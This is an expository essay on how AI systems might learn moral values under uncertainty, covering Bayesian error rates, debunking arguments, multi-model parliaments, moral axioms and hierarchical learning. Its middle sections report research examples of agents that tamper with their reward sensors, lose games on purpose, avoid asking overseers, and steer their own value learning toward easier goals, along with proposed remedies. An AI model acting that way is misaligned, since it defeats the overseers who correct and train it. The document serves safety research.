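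Error rates may also differ between kinds of judgement. McGrath remarks in her book that "slavery is unjust" now seems obvious to many people but would once have seemed false to countless others who fully understood it. Phillips replies that claims about moral reasons, such as the claim that an act's causing pain is a reason not to do it, have a better record. If he is right, designers could reasonably assume a lower error rate for supervisors' claims about reasons than for their final verdicts. That would help exclude S, since few people would offer a patient's lack of relatives as a reason for deceiving her.

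Asking more people about the two disputed lies would help more than refining these numbers. Suppose the error rate is still 10%, and one new supervisor judges the lie to the patient with dementia while another judges the lie before surgery. The rival then leads by about 36 to 1 if both approve, and K leads by about 28 to 1 if both condemn. This works only if the new supervisors do not share the earlier ones' mistake. Asking more of Kant's contemporaries about unequal marriage, for example, could have produced many more verdicts in its favour without correcting the error.

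A designer can also easily evade the penalty on flexible theories by accident. Suppose she reads the twenty verdicts, writes down the rule "lying is wrong except to patients with dementia or facing surgery", and gives it the same prior as K. The rule now wins by 81 to 1, because its pair of exceptions no longer shares a prior with the 189 other pairs she would have had to consider before reading the verdicts. A system that generates new hypotheses to fit its data can make the same mistake thousands of times a day.

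She may still have had good reason to expect those exceptions. Perhaps she thought from the start that a patient with dementia may be unable to use the truth, and that news just before surgery could do harm. If she had given that pair a tenth of the rival's prior, the rival would have won by about 8 to 1 even with 10% error. An exception we can justify in advance therefore needs much less support from the verdicts than one that only the verdicts suggest.

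### If morality has many exceptions

Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, will object to all of this because they deny that there are true, exceptionless moral principles. On their view, a feature that counts against an act in one situation may not matter in another, and a wise person judges each situation individually. They may suspect that a method that treats unusual verdicts as noise will ignore real moral differences. Powers sets their view aside because most ethicists reject it. Beckstead says that the moral truth may be messy, and notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are very sceptical of simplicity as a guide in ethics.

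The averaging allows for a morality with many exceptions, and the evidence can favour one if the judges are reliable enough. Consider a hypothesis on which each kind of lie has an independent one-in-ten chance of being permissible. With 10% error, it gives each approval a probability of 0.18 and each condemnation 0.82, and it loses to K by about 1.6 to 1. With 2% error, it wins by about 5 to 1. A more extreme hypothesis, on which each kind of lie is as likely to be permissible as wrong, loses to K by about 1,600 to 1 with 10% error and 290 to 1 with 2%, because it gives each of the eighteen condemnations a probability of only one half.

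Particularists are likely to claim that judgements about particular cases are reliable. Hanson cites Dancy as thinking that we should not doubt our intuitions about such cases. Someone who accepts both particularism and the reliability of these judgements will treat nearly every exception in the data as real, which is justified if the judges are that reliable. Past opinion about slaves, women and religious dissidents makes this hard to believe of people in general, as Beckstead argues. It may be more plausible of an experienced nurse judging a patient she knows well, which is the kind of judgement that particularists admire and that written descriptions leave out.

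Even if they are right, their view would be hard to build into a system that has to act on cases nobody has judged. The hypothesis with a one-in-ten chance of exceptions has the same defect as Neth's prior that treated every sequence of colours as equally likely. Under both, old cases provide no information about new ones. The probability that a new kind of lie is permissible stays at 0.1 until the system asks someone about it.

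## Allowing for biased evidence and for evidence the system can influence

Suppose twenty people call an act wrong. If each has an independent 10% chance of error, as the hospital's designers assumed of their supervisors, each verdict multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by nine. Together they multiply the odds by 9²⁰, or about twelve billion billion, and hardly any prior could outweigh that.

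Now suppose the designers allow a 30% chance that all twenty share a bias so strong that they would condemn the act whether or not it was wrong. In the other 70% of cases, their errors are independent as before. After n people have all said "wrong", the evidence favours that verdict by

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ)

The top line is the probability of n condemnations if the act is wrong, and the bottom line is the probability if it is permissible. For twenty people, the ratio is 0.385 / 0.300, or about 1.3 to 1. For two people, it would be 2.8 to 1.

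| People who all say "wrong" | Odds for "wrong", independent errors | Odds for "wrong", 30% chance of shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 81 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1.8 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion | 1.3 |

### Why more agreement can weaken the case

The third condemnation lowers the odds that the act is wrong because it is slightly more probable if the act is permissible. If the act is permissible, the first two people were almost certainly biased, since two unbiased people would both have had to make a mistake. A third member of a biased group is sure to agree with them, so the probability of another "wrong" is about 0.98. If the act is wrong, the first two may well have been unbiased, and an unbiased third person has a 10% chance of dissenting, so the probability is only about 0.93.

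Even if the act were wrong, an average of two in twenty unbiased people would approve of it, so unanimous condemnation is a sign of bias. Suppose a biased person still has a 1% chance of approving. Twenty condemnations then favour "wrong" by about 1.3 to 1, but the ratio rises to 4.8 to 1 if one of the twenty people approves and 43 to 1 if two do. A little dissent makes the majority more believable because it shows that people were free to disagree.

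The 30% figure is part of the designers' prior, and much smaller figures also matter. With a 1% chance of a total shared bias, the odds peak at about 67 to 1 after three people and fall to 13 to 1 after twenty. Only someone practically certain that the group had no common bias could reach odds near 9²⁰, and more verdicts from the same group cannot provide that certainty.

Asking different people can help a great deal. If the twenty people come in pairs from ten communities, and each community has an independent 30% chance of a shared bias, twenty condemnations favour "wrong" by about 32,000 to 1. This figure assumes that the biases have separate causes. A bias that evolution gave to the whole species would affect everyone the system could ask.

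### What a debunking story should change

Debunking arguments claim that something unrelated to moral truth caused a moral belief. For example, parents may think they owe more to their own children than to strangers because ancestors who thought so left more descendants, which would have happened whether or not the belief was true. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo works out how much such an explanation should reduce our confidence in the belief.

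Yeo starts from a moral hypothesis h with a prior of 0.5, which both sides of the dispute are supposed to grant. The evidence is a person's intuition that h is true. If she has that intuition with probability 0.9 when h is true and 0.1 when it is false, her confidence in h should rise to 0.9. Then she hears the debunking story, and her confidence becomes

P(h | I, S) = P(I | S, h) × P(h) / [P(I | S, h) × P(h) + P(I | S, not h) × P(not h)]

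where I is the intuition and S is the story. The story works by changing the two likelihoods, and Yeo distinguishes two ways in which it can do so.

According to some stories, people could easily have had different intuitions while the moral facts stayed the same, which lowers the true-positive rate. If P(I | S, h) is 0.5 instead of 0.9, confidence in h falls from 0.9 to 0.83. According to others, people would have had the intuition even if the moral facts had been different, which raises the false-positive rate. If P(I | S, not h) is 0.5 instead of 0.1, confidence in h falls from 0.9 to 0.64. Yeo proves that a small rise in the false-positive rate always lowers confidence in h more than an equal fall in the true-positive rate, provided the intuition initially counted in favour of h.

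At least one of these changes has to occur for the story to reduce anyone's confidence:

- P(I | S, h) < P(I | h), or
- P(I | S, not h) > P(I | not h).

Either is enough if the other rate stays the same. A story that halved both rates would leave confidence at 0.9, because only their ratio matters.

Both conditions compare the debunking story with the weight a person had previously given to the intuition, so the same story affects some people more than others. Suppose two designers start with even odds that an act is wrong, see twenty people condemn it, and then learn that the group was biased. The designer who had assumed independent errors must drop from near certainty to 0.5, while the one who had allowed a 30% chance of bias drops only from 0.56. Yeo adds that somebody who had given an intuition far too little weight should become more confident on hearing a story that puts the intuition's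 true-positive rate at 0.5.

None of this shows that h is false. If the story makes the intuition equally likely whether or not h is true, confidence in h returns to the prior. It falls below the prior only if the intuition is more likely when h is false, as it would be if an evil demon with moral expertise had planted misleading intuitions in us. So if a designer gives h a prior of 0.99, confidence in h will still be 0.99 after a complete debunking. Yeo thinks that relying on such a prior merely stipulates the problem away. Chappell, who defends substantive starting points in ethics, would presumably answer that some claims, such as "pain is bad", deserve a high prior independently of intuitions about cases.

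Yeo's formula also assumes that the story on its own leaves the probability of h unchanged, just as learning that a medical test is unreliable doesn't change a doctor's estimate of whether an untested patient is ill. Some philosophers deny this. David Enoch argues that evolution tends to produce beliefs that promote survival, and that survival tends to be good, so an evolutionary origin is some evidence for a moral belief. If the false-positive story above raised the probability of h from 0.5 to 0.6 by itself, confidence would end at 0.73 instead of 0.64. But "survival tends to be good" is itself a moral claim, which the debunker may refuse to grant. Yeo notes that defenders of such replies usually claim only a weak connection, which may not be enough to restore a high credence.

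Designers also need to avoid counting the same defect twice. Yeo accepts Elizabeth O'Neill's argument that evidence about a belief's immediate causes takes priority over evidence about its distant causes. If we already knew how reliably a nurse's present way of thinking led her to correct verdicts about lying, we would learn nothing more about those verdicts from how evolution produced that way of thinking.

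### Debunking arguments and AI systems

Dale and Saad (2024) ask in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* what evolutionary debunking means for AI systems that must act on suitable values. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which a man discovers that a pill caused his belief that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by luck, but he no longer has any justification for it.

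Debunking arguments can be local, targeting particular values, or global, targeting all values in some domain, such as morality. François Jaquet's argument is local because it targets our preference for our own species, which he traces to tribalism. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. Joyce and Sharon Street have given global arguments. In a Bayesian system, a local argument would shift probability between moral hypotheses, while a successful global one would cancel the evidence for all of them and leave the system with little but its prior.

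Dale and Saad argue that a designer can't escape a global argument by telling the system to follow whichever moral theory is true, because choosing this instruction over others takes a moral judgement, which the argument would also undermine. They also don't think designers can escape by treating moral facts as products of human attitudes, since evolution may have shaped our beliefs about what morality is as well.

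They consider global arguments the least plausible kind. When an argument would require people to give up much of what they believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Other critics object that the same reasoning would discredit many beliefs outside ethics. Dale and Saad do not try to settle these disputes, but they note that an unsound argument can still matter because a machine might accept it.

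Debunking can matter even when a system's hypotheses are about what people value. The cause of a value does not change whether people hold it, but people may want their values to take account of good evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. A system that ignored this wish would serve them badly by their own standards.

Dale and Saad argue that keeping the arguments away from a capable system is unlikely to work. The premises are scattered through any large body of text, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. Training a system to accept some of the arguments is also risky, because a system that learned to discount preferences with tribal origins might go on to discount the importance of friends and family. It might also look for whichever arguments would rid it of values that were hard to satisfy,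 which Dale and Saad call a form of value tampering.

Dale and Saad recommend that systems err on the side of changing their values too little. They argue that responding well to a debunking argument would not make a dangerous system safe, whereas responding badly could make almost any powerful system dangerous. This argument assumes that the system's present values are at least tolerable. A system this cautious, built in ancient Athens with the values of its time, would have kept accepting slavery for a long time. Dale and Saad can answer that they also want overseers to be able to correct the system, so that a mistake need not be permanent.

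Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which may act only when a majority, or perhaps all, of its members agree. In their illustration, engineers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to be a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality, and then show all three invented evidence that evolution, not moral truth, explains why people think premature death is bad. The members vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, not knowing that the person is hypothetical. One vote against is enough to prevent it. The hope is that different arguments will mislead different members, so that the parliament fails to act instead of acting terribly.

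The twenty verdicts show that this depends on the members' errors being independent. If each of three members had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving the killing, all three would approve it once in a thousand votes. If there were also a 5% chance that the argument exploited a flaw common to all three, the risk would be about fifty times as high. Copies of one model could easily share such a flaw. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' architecture and training data as well as their instructions. They also suggest requiring members to reason and vote independently to guard against collusion and groupthink, but this does nothing about errors the members had from the start. They present the parliament as a proposal for experiments, and acknowledge that it suits only decisions where doing nothing for a while is fairly safe, so it would not suit driving a car on a motorway.

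### When the learner can choose its evidence

A system that acts while it is still learning can affect what people tell it. Armstrong illustrates the danger with an example from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to the hypotheses that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. Each cake is worth one point under the first hypothesis, and each death is worth one point under the second. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks nobody, the cake has an expected value of 0.5 points and the deaths have an expected value of 1.5, so it chooses the deaths.

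The agent could ask its programmer, and it has already worked out that the programmer would say "cake". It would then bake one cake, worth 1 point. Not asking leads to 1.5 points, so it does not ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give something up to hear the same answer. In both cases the agent judges its learning by how easy the resulting values will be to satisfy.

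Such an agent might manufacture evidence as well as seek ignorance. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that does this while learning from a reward signal which of two utility functions is correct.

| Utility function | Prior | Neutral position | Losing the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
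| u₂, losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

By these probabilities, losing is worth −1/3, and the agent should avoid it. But the agent can also rig its reward sensor to always display 1. If it loses and then reads a 1, it concludes that u₂ must be correct, because u₁ would have produced −1, and under u₂ losing is worth 1. The agent therefore rigs the sensor and loses on purpose, steering its evidence towards the less probable goal because that goal is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter warn that systems that learn values from people's behaviour or advice have the same incentive, at least in their simplest forms.

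### The constraint that removes the incentive

For any action a and moral hypothesis H, coherence guarantees that

Σ P(o | a) × P(H | a, o) = P(H | a)

where the sum runs over everything the system might observe after a. Once it has settled on an action, a coherent system cannot expect the result to move its probabilities in a particular direction. To remove the incentive to choose its own evidence, the designers have to add that, for every action open to the system,

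P(H | a) = P(H)

The system's choice must not itself affect how probable it considers a moral hypothesis. Armstrong calls this requirement "conservation of expected ethics". The system can still learn from what it observes. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, deciding to look in the fridge should not change my belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Rigging the sensor is like holding up a picture of milk while looking in the fridge.

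The axioms do not imply this second equation, and for most hypotheses it would be absurd. A coherent person believes that a window is more likely to break if they throw a stone at it. Armstrong's agent treats "baking cakes is right" the same way, giving it a probability of 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it does not. The chess player gives u₂ a probability of 1 if it loses with a rigged sensor. Its probabilities for each action add up properly, but they amount to believing that rigging the sensor makes losing the correct goal. To exclude this, somebody has to add a substantive constraint to the prior, namely that the agent's choices cannot change which goal is correct.

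An agent that met the constraint would have no reason to avoid the programmer. If it already knows that she would say "cake", and trusts her, it should give cakes a probability of 1 whether or not it asks. A chess player that knew its sensor was stuck at 1 would likewise ignore the reading, since it would see a 1 whichever function was correct.

In principle, designers could get this result by telling the agent exactly how each state of the world distorts the signal. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings, so they restrict the agent's actions instead. The agent forecasts its reward signal in two ways, once from its model of the world, including its sensors, and once from its beliefs about which utility function is correct. It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, the probability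 of a reading of 1 is 1 under the first forecast and 1/3 under the second, so the agent is barred from any action that might lead to that state. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way has nothing to gain from tampering, and its designers do not need to list the actions that count as tampering.

They tested the idea in a toy world with twenty states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at its highest reading. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and the paper leaves open how to ensure this in general. Even when the theorem applies, the restriction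 removes only the motive for tampering, so the agent could still distort its signal by accident or receive one that somebody else had distorted.

Later work analyses the same incentives with causal diagrams. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles that remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists the case in which an agent influences the people who train it, and explains that the proposed remedies work by removing causal links.

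### Keeping the average fixed is not enough

A system can satisfy the equation P(H | a) = P(H) and still manipulate what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays and will also make it want that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that will make it want its opponent to win instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the equation holds. But the agent presses the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

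Armstrong had met the same difficulty in his 2015 paper and proposed a stronger condition, that for every action a and every fact F,

P(H | F, a) = P(H | F)

The switch does not meet this condition, because if the coin lands heads, the agent will want white to win if it left the switch alone and black to win if it pressed the switch. Armstrong suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful, and did not know how to build an agent that satisfied it.

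The later paper describes a similar ideal, which it calls an uninfluenceable learning process. In such a process, facts about the environment determine the correct goal, or at least its probability, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. The paper's main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The right career is worth 10 points if it is banking and 1 if it is medicine. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either of them reveals the right career. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother lost the child a point under either career, the child would still ask her, for 9 points instead of 1. The fault lies in the rule that turns an answer into a goal, so the child can have good Bayesian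 beliefs about what both parents will say and still behave this way.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on this problem in a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and took the money. It earned 4.9 points by its own uncertain standards but lost 0.1 by the standard it would have learned from either parent. In another version, all four combinations of answers were equally likely, and the designers meant the mother's answer to count. The agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected 5.2 points but actually averaged 2.45.

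Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Bostrom's agent had to maximize the values described in a sealed envelope. If someone will write the description an hour from now, the agent can gain by writing it first. If its goal is whatever would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, a forged letter is no evidence about that goal. In the grid, an agent with this kind of goal treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asked her. It went straight to the stethoscope when she would have said "doctor", and averaged 5.0 points in the version where the standard agent averaged 2.45.

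A designer still has to define "mother" and "answer" in terms a machine can use. The approach also conflicts with Dale and Saad's view that overseers should be able to correct a system's values as it runs. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process at run time, the agent will almost certainly have some way to influence that process.

Armstrong's earlier paper describes a way to allow such changes without giving the agent a reason to cause or resist them. When its overseers replace one utility function with another, the agent receives a fixed adjustment to its total score. If it expected 5 points from its old goal and expects 2 from the new one, the adjustment is 3, so it expects 5 either way. The agent then pursues only its current goal until the change and only the new one afterwards. Before the change, it would sacrifice anything its future goal might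 need for a tiny gain on its current goal, and it may not protect the mechanism that lets people correct it. This design replaces one goal with another instead of revising probabilities over moral hypotheses, so it avoids the problem partly by giving up Bayesian value learning.

These results are all theorems and toy experiments, so they show what an agent would gain by influencing its evidence, not how often trained systems do so. They are also easier to apply when the hypotheses are about what is right. If a hospital's system talks a supervisor into approving of lies, it changes her opinion but not whether the lies are wrong, and a good likelihood function would give her new opinion little weight.

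When the hypotheses are about what patients value, the system can change which of them is true. It might persuade patients to want the cheapest treatment, and the designers could prevent this by having it aim at what patients would have wanted if they had never spoken to it. But a patient may also change her mind because the system explained a treatment honestly, and she would not want the designers to ignore the choice she made once she understood it. To count this change of mind but exclude the first kind, the designers need a view about which ways of changing someone's mind are fair.

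## Building in moral assumptions or learning them from people

Designers need moral assumptions that neither coherence nor observed behaviour can supply. They can write these into the system or let it learn them from people. Built-in assumptions can protect the system from bad teachers, but they also preserve the designers' mistakes. If the system learns its assumptions, later teachers can correct or corrupt them.

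### Axioms that no teacher can override

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within fifteen hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and also claimed to love it, and Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, uses the case to argue that a machine that learns norms only from people can reach true moral beliefs only by the luck of having good teachers, since bad ones could just as easily have taught it the opposite.

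Olson exempts conventions from this complaint. No deeper principle makes a business suit the right thing to wear to a meeting, so a newcomer can only learn the convention from other people. But he wants a machine to trace its moral beliefs back to first principles. If a troll tells it to hate some group, it should treat the message as evidence of what some people think but ignore it when deciding what to do.

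Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a system that combines people's statements about what is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It does this using Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of Bayesian probability that needs no prior. The system also has five built-in axioms, which override people's statements in any situation they cover. Four forbid harming an agent, hindering freedom, being unfair and hindering access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. The system's background knowledge includes the facts that dogs are agents and that kicking an agent harms it, so it classifies kicking a dog as impermissible no matter how many people recommend it.

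To test the axioms, researchers took 133 descriptions of transgressions from studies of moral development, such as hitting people and eating with one's fingers, and reversed the verdict on each. They trained the system on these reversed verdicts, according to which people ought to do these things. They then questioned it about the 109 distinct cases, with and without the axioms.

| | Without axioms | With axioms |
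|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Those based on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Those based on an obligation | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Reversed conventions learned | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The one convention it failed to learn was about talking back to a teacher, which it had linked to harm.

The obligations failed because a duty to help does not logically require every specific way of helping, whereas a ban on harm forbids every specific way of harming someone. The axiom therefore could not block a claim such as "you should not help someone that is injured". Olson and Forbus suggest adding narrower duties, such as donating once a year.

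The perfect score on prohibitions mainly shows that the program can apply the principles it was given. When the original studies disagreed about whether a transgression was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus relabelled it to agree with their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. The test did not involve tampering with the background knowledge, and a teacher who convinced the system that dogs are not agents could get around the ban on harm without disputing it.

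The hospital's designers could make "deceiving a patient is impermissible" an axiom. A prohibition applies in every more specific case, so this would exclude S, the rule that permits lying to patients without relatives, but also the defensible exception for patients who have asked not to hear the truth. In Bayesian terms, an axiom has a prior of 1, and every rule that conflicts with it has a prior of 0.

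Axioms can also conflict with one another. A surgeon's duty to cure a patient can conflict with a duty not to harm her, since the cure may require cutting her. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas, which people might resolve by comparing degrees of harm or remove by inventing something like anaesthesia. A system that has to advise on an operation today still needs a way to weigh the two axioms.

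Olson also considers the objection that axioms are just more testimony, which the system accepts because its designers said so, much as a believer might accept a commandment because God gave it. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any one society. But the more abstract a principle is, the more the system must rely on background knowledge to apply it, and societies have disagreed a great deal about who can be harmed. The system still depends on luck in who designs it. That may be an improvement, since designers can publish five axioms for others to criticise, whereas nobody can vet everyone who talks to a chatbot.

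### Learning a prior from related cases

A hierarchical Bayesian learner has hypotheses about particular rules and, at a higher level, about general patterns that the rules may share. It uses what it learns about the patterns as its prior for the next rule.

Suppose the hospital's system knows ten other duties to patients, such as relieving pain and keeping records private, and has learned that none of them depends on whether a patient has relatives. It gives two possible patterns a probability of 50% each. Under the first, each duty has a 50% chance of having an exception for patients without relatives. Under the second, the chance is 1%. Before it knew about the ten duties, the system would have given the duty not to lie a 25.5% chance of having this exception. Ten duties without the exception reduce the first pattern's probability to about 0.1%, and the chance that the duty not to lie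 has the exception falls to about 1%.

Without seeing any judgements about lying to patients without relatives, the system has reached nearly the same low prior for S that its designers could have written in. To do so, it had to assume that the duty not to lie resembles the other duties. If the staff neglected such patients in all ten respects, the same calculation would raise the chance of the exception to 50%.

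Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use this kind of inference to model how children learn to trade off people's interests. In their model, a person values an outcome at

U = (1 − γ) × (own welfare) + γ × Σ αⱼ × (welfare of person j)

where γ is the weight she gives to others in general and αⱼ is the weight she gives to person j. She does not need a separate αⱼ for everyone she might meet. She has weights for a few kinds of relationship, namely kin, members of her group, people she exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. To get αⱼ, she adds up the weights that apply to person j, plus a term φⱼ for any personal feeling. A further weight, on herself, equals 1 − γ.

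Suppose a woman's weights are 0.3 on herself, 0.4 on kin and 0.3 on all people, and she can give up 4 units of welfare to give someone else 5. For a stranger, the result is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 0.3 × 5 = −0.15, so she tends to refuse. For her brother, αⱼ is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the result is 1.25, so she tends to help. Anyone who learned her weights could predict how she would treat a cousin she had never met.

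The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so observing one member provides information about the rest. The researchers simulated a society of twenty people in two groups and let a learner watch up to 2,000 of their decisions, most of them made by its own relatives and group. It quickly inferred the weights of the people it saw often, but remained very uncertain about the other group's weights.

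The model also describes how learners choose weights of their own. In "external alignment", they move towards the weights of people they value, starting with whoever cares for them. In "internal alignment", they adjust their weights to fit their feelings about particular people. The researchers' example is Huckleberry Finn, whose attachment to Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. He could resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people in general.

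They then simulated many generations of a society that cared mainly about kin and group. If 25% of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial weights predominated after three generations. If only 5% did, very little changed. When people were more likely to become attached to those they met often, who mostly belonged to their own group, impartial weights took about ten generations to predominate, even at the 25% rate. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change, whatever percentage became attached.

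Attachments within the group did not make an impartial society parochial again. The researchers call this a "moral ratchet effect". But hatred of one person could narrow an individual's values, so the effect does not guarantee progress. The researchers set the feelings by hand, so the simulations show what follows from certain attachments, not how often real people form them.

A designer who copied external alignment would have to decide whom the machine should value, and as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out, a demagogue can spread narrow values just as a saint can spread broad ones. Internal alignment can produce values that nobody in the society holds yet, but whether they are better is a moral question outside the model. The researchers treat the amount of built-in morality as a trade-off, because a machine with too little learns slowly and generalises poorly, while one with too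 much may be unable to represent the variety of people's values.

### Learning rules from examples of wrongdoing

The model weighs people's welfare but leaves out flat prohibitions such as "do not lie". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues refer to work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and others on how people could learn these. Nichols relies on what psychologists call the size principle. If examples are drawn from the cases a rule covers, a narrow rule that fits them all predicts them better than a broad one, under which other kinds of examples would probably have appeared too. Children mostly hear about people who did harm and seldom about people who failed to prevent it, so they can reasonably infer a rule against doing harm instead of a broader rule that also forbids letting it happen, without being born with either.

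The size principle would be dangerous in the hospital. Suppose a fifth of its patients have no relatives, and supervisors give twenty examples of wrongful lies, all told to patients with relatives. If the system treats these as random examples of wrongful lies and ignores mistakes, the probability that all twenty involve patients with relatives is 1 under S and 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, under K, the rule that all lies to patients are wrong. The evidence now favours S over K by 87 to 1. N is ruled out because it allows no wrongful lies. Starting from the even prior, S ends at about 0.99. The skewed prior gave K 0.66 and S 0.01, but the evidence turns those odds of 66 to 1 against S into about 1.3 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 0.57.

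A general criticism of Nichols's account is that the inference is only as good as the learner's assumption about how teachers choose their examples. The supervisors may have worked on a ward where every patient had visitors, in which case the missing examples have nothing to do with morality and the evidence again favours neither rule. The account can explain why it is reasonable for a child to conclude that her community follows a certain rule, but it doesn't establish whether the rule is right.

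Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that general-purpose learning might be enough to make a machine sensitive to ethical considerations. He argues that infants listen to speech for many months, constantly forming expectations and learning when these turn out wrong. This is his reply to theorists who used to argue that children hear too little language to learn grammar without an innate module for it. Machines with fairly generic learning methods have picked up grammatical structure from text in a similar way, and Railton asks whether they could also learn from human interaction which features of a situation matter ethically.

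Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, and to predict what they will do, she has to learn to represent their goals and beliefs separately from her own. By the age of three or four, children question an authority's rules if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Olson draws on research into this ability to explain what axioms should do, while Railton's account suggests that children may acquire it without being given axioms.

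Railton hopes that an ethical capacity learned as part of general intelligence would be hard to remove without damaging that intelligence. He cites research finding that psychopaths have trouble controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community of knowledge is easier than building one.

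The weak point is the step from detecting ethical features to responding to them well. A good confidence trickster knows what his victims want and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Railton says that a machine could give other people's goals intrinsic weight, but learning to predict people does not by itself make a machine do so or determine how large the weight should be. Learning to predict people could still give a machine concepts such as consent and harm, which would help it recognize why having relatives is a strange basis for an exception.

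### Evolved values as a starting point

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using science to determine the content of a value learner. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. The post argues that a machine first needs a definition of "human values", and defines them as the moral intuitions that nearly everyone shares because of a common genetic inheritance. The definition doesn't cover matters on which people disagree, but it may include conditional values, such as giving more weight to social cohesion if one grew up in a society in danger.

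The proposal is attractive for someone choosing likelihoods because the author wants the definition to include a "theory of errors", which would explain when people are likely to be wrong about what they value, for instance in environments very unlike the ones our ancestors evolved in. A system with such a theory could give less weight to the judgements most likely to be mistaken. The author also observes that one description of human values fits into a genome of about 4 gigabytes, but that description is short only for a reader that can turn a genome into a person.

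A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objects that evolved values are tribal, and that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. The author answers that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, it makes sense to define one's tribe as roughly the whole species. The commenter replies that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. They also doubt that a machine with human values would be safe, because people want power and survival so much. The author agrees that human-like behaviour is a poor starting point for a safe machine.

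The dispute over tribalism shows how much the definition leaves open. Evolution explains why people favour their own group, but treating the whole species as that group depends on a judgement about what we now have reason to care about. The author argues that our ability to reflect on our values also evolved, which may be true, but people who reflect still reach different conclusions. The author sets aside the question of what is right and aims only to serve what people value, so debunking arguments about moral truth do not directly threaten the proposal. A designer who cares about what is right would need a further argument that evolution favoured the right values.

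### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil describe a firefighting robot that can save either the insulin or the unconscious patient. The robot gives utilitarianism less weight when it cannot forecast well. They argue that other circumstances should change credences too. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park deserves less weight when an ambulance must reach an injured person, because whoever made the rule did not foresee the emergency.

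Their method can give the same theory a different credence for each action, which has an odd result. In one version of the example, the robot considers act utilitarianism, which calls for calculating the consequences of every act, and two-level utilitarianism, which calls for following rules in familiar cases and calculating in unfamiliar ones. The insulin is in the left room and the patient is in the right. A rule about saving lives covers the right room, so two-level utilitarianism keeps its full weight there. Assessing the left room under either theory, or the right room under act utilitarianism, requires difficult calculations. Szabo and Modgil multiply the weights for these three assessments by 0.1, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to one.

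| | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The left room scores higher on both theories, but the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an action that ranks higher than another on every theory should also rank higher overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of methods for combining theories, as long as the circumstances can change the credences freely enough.

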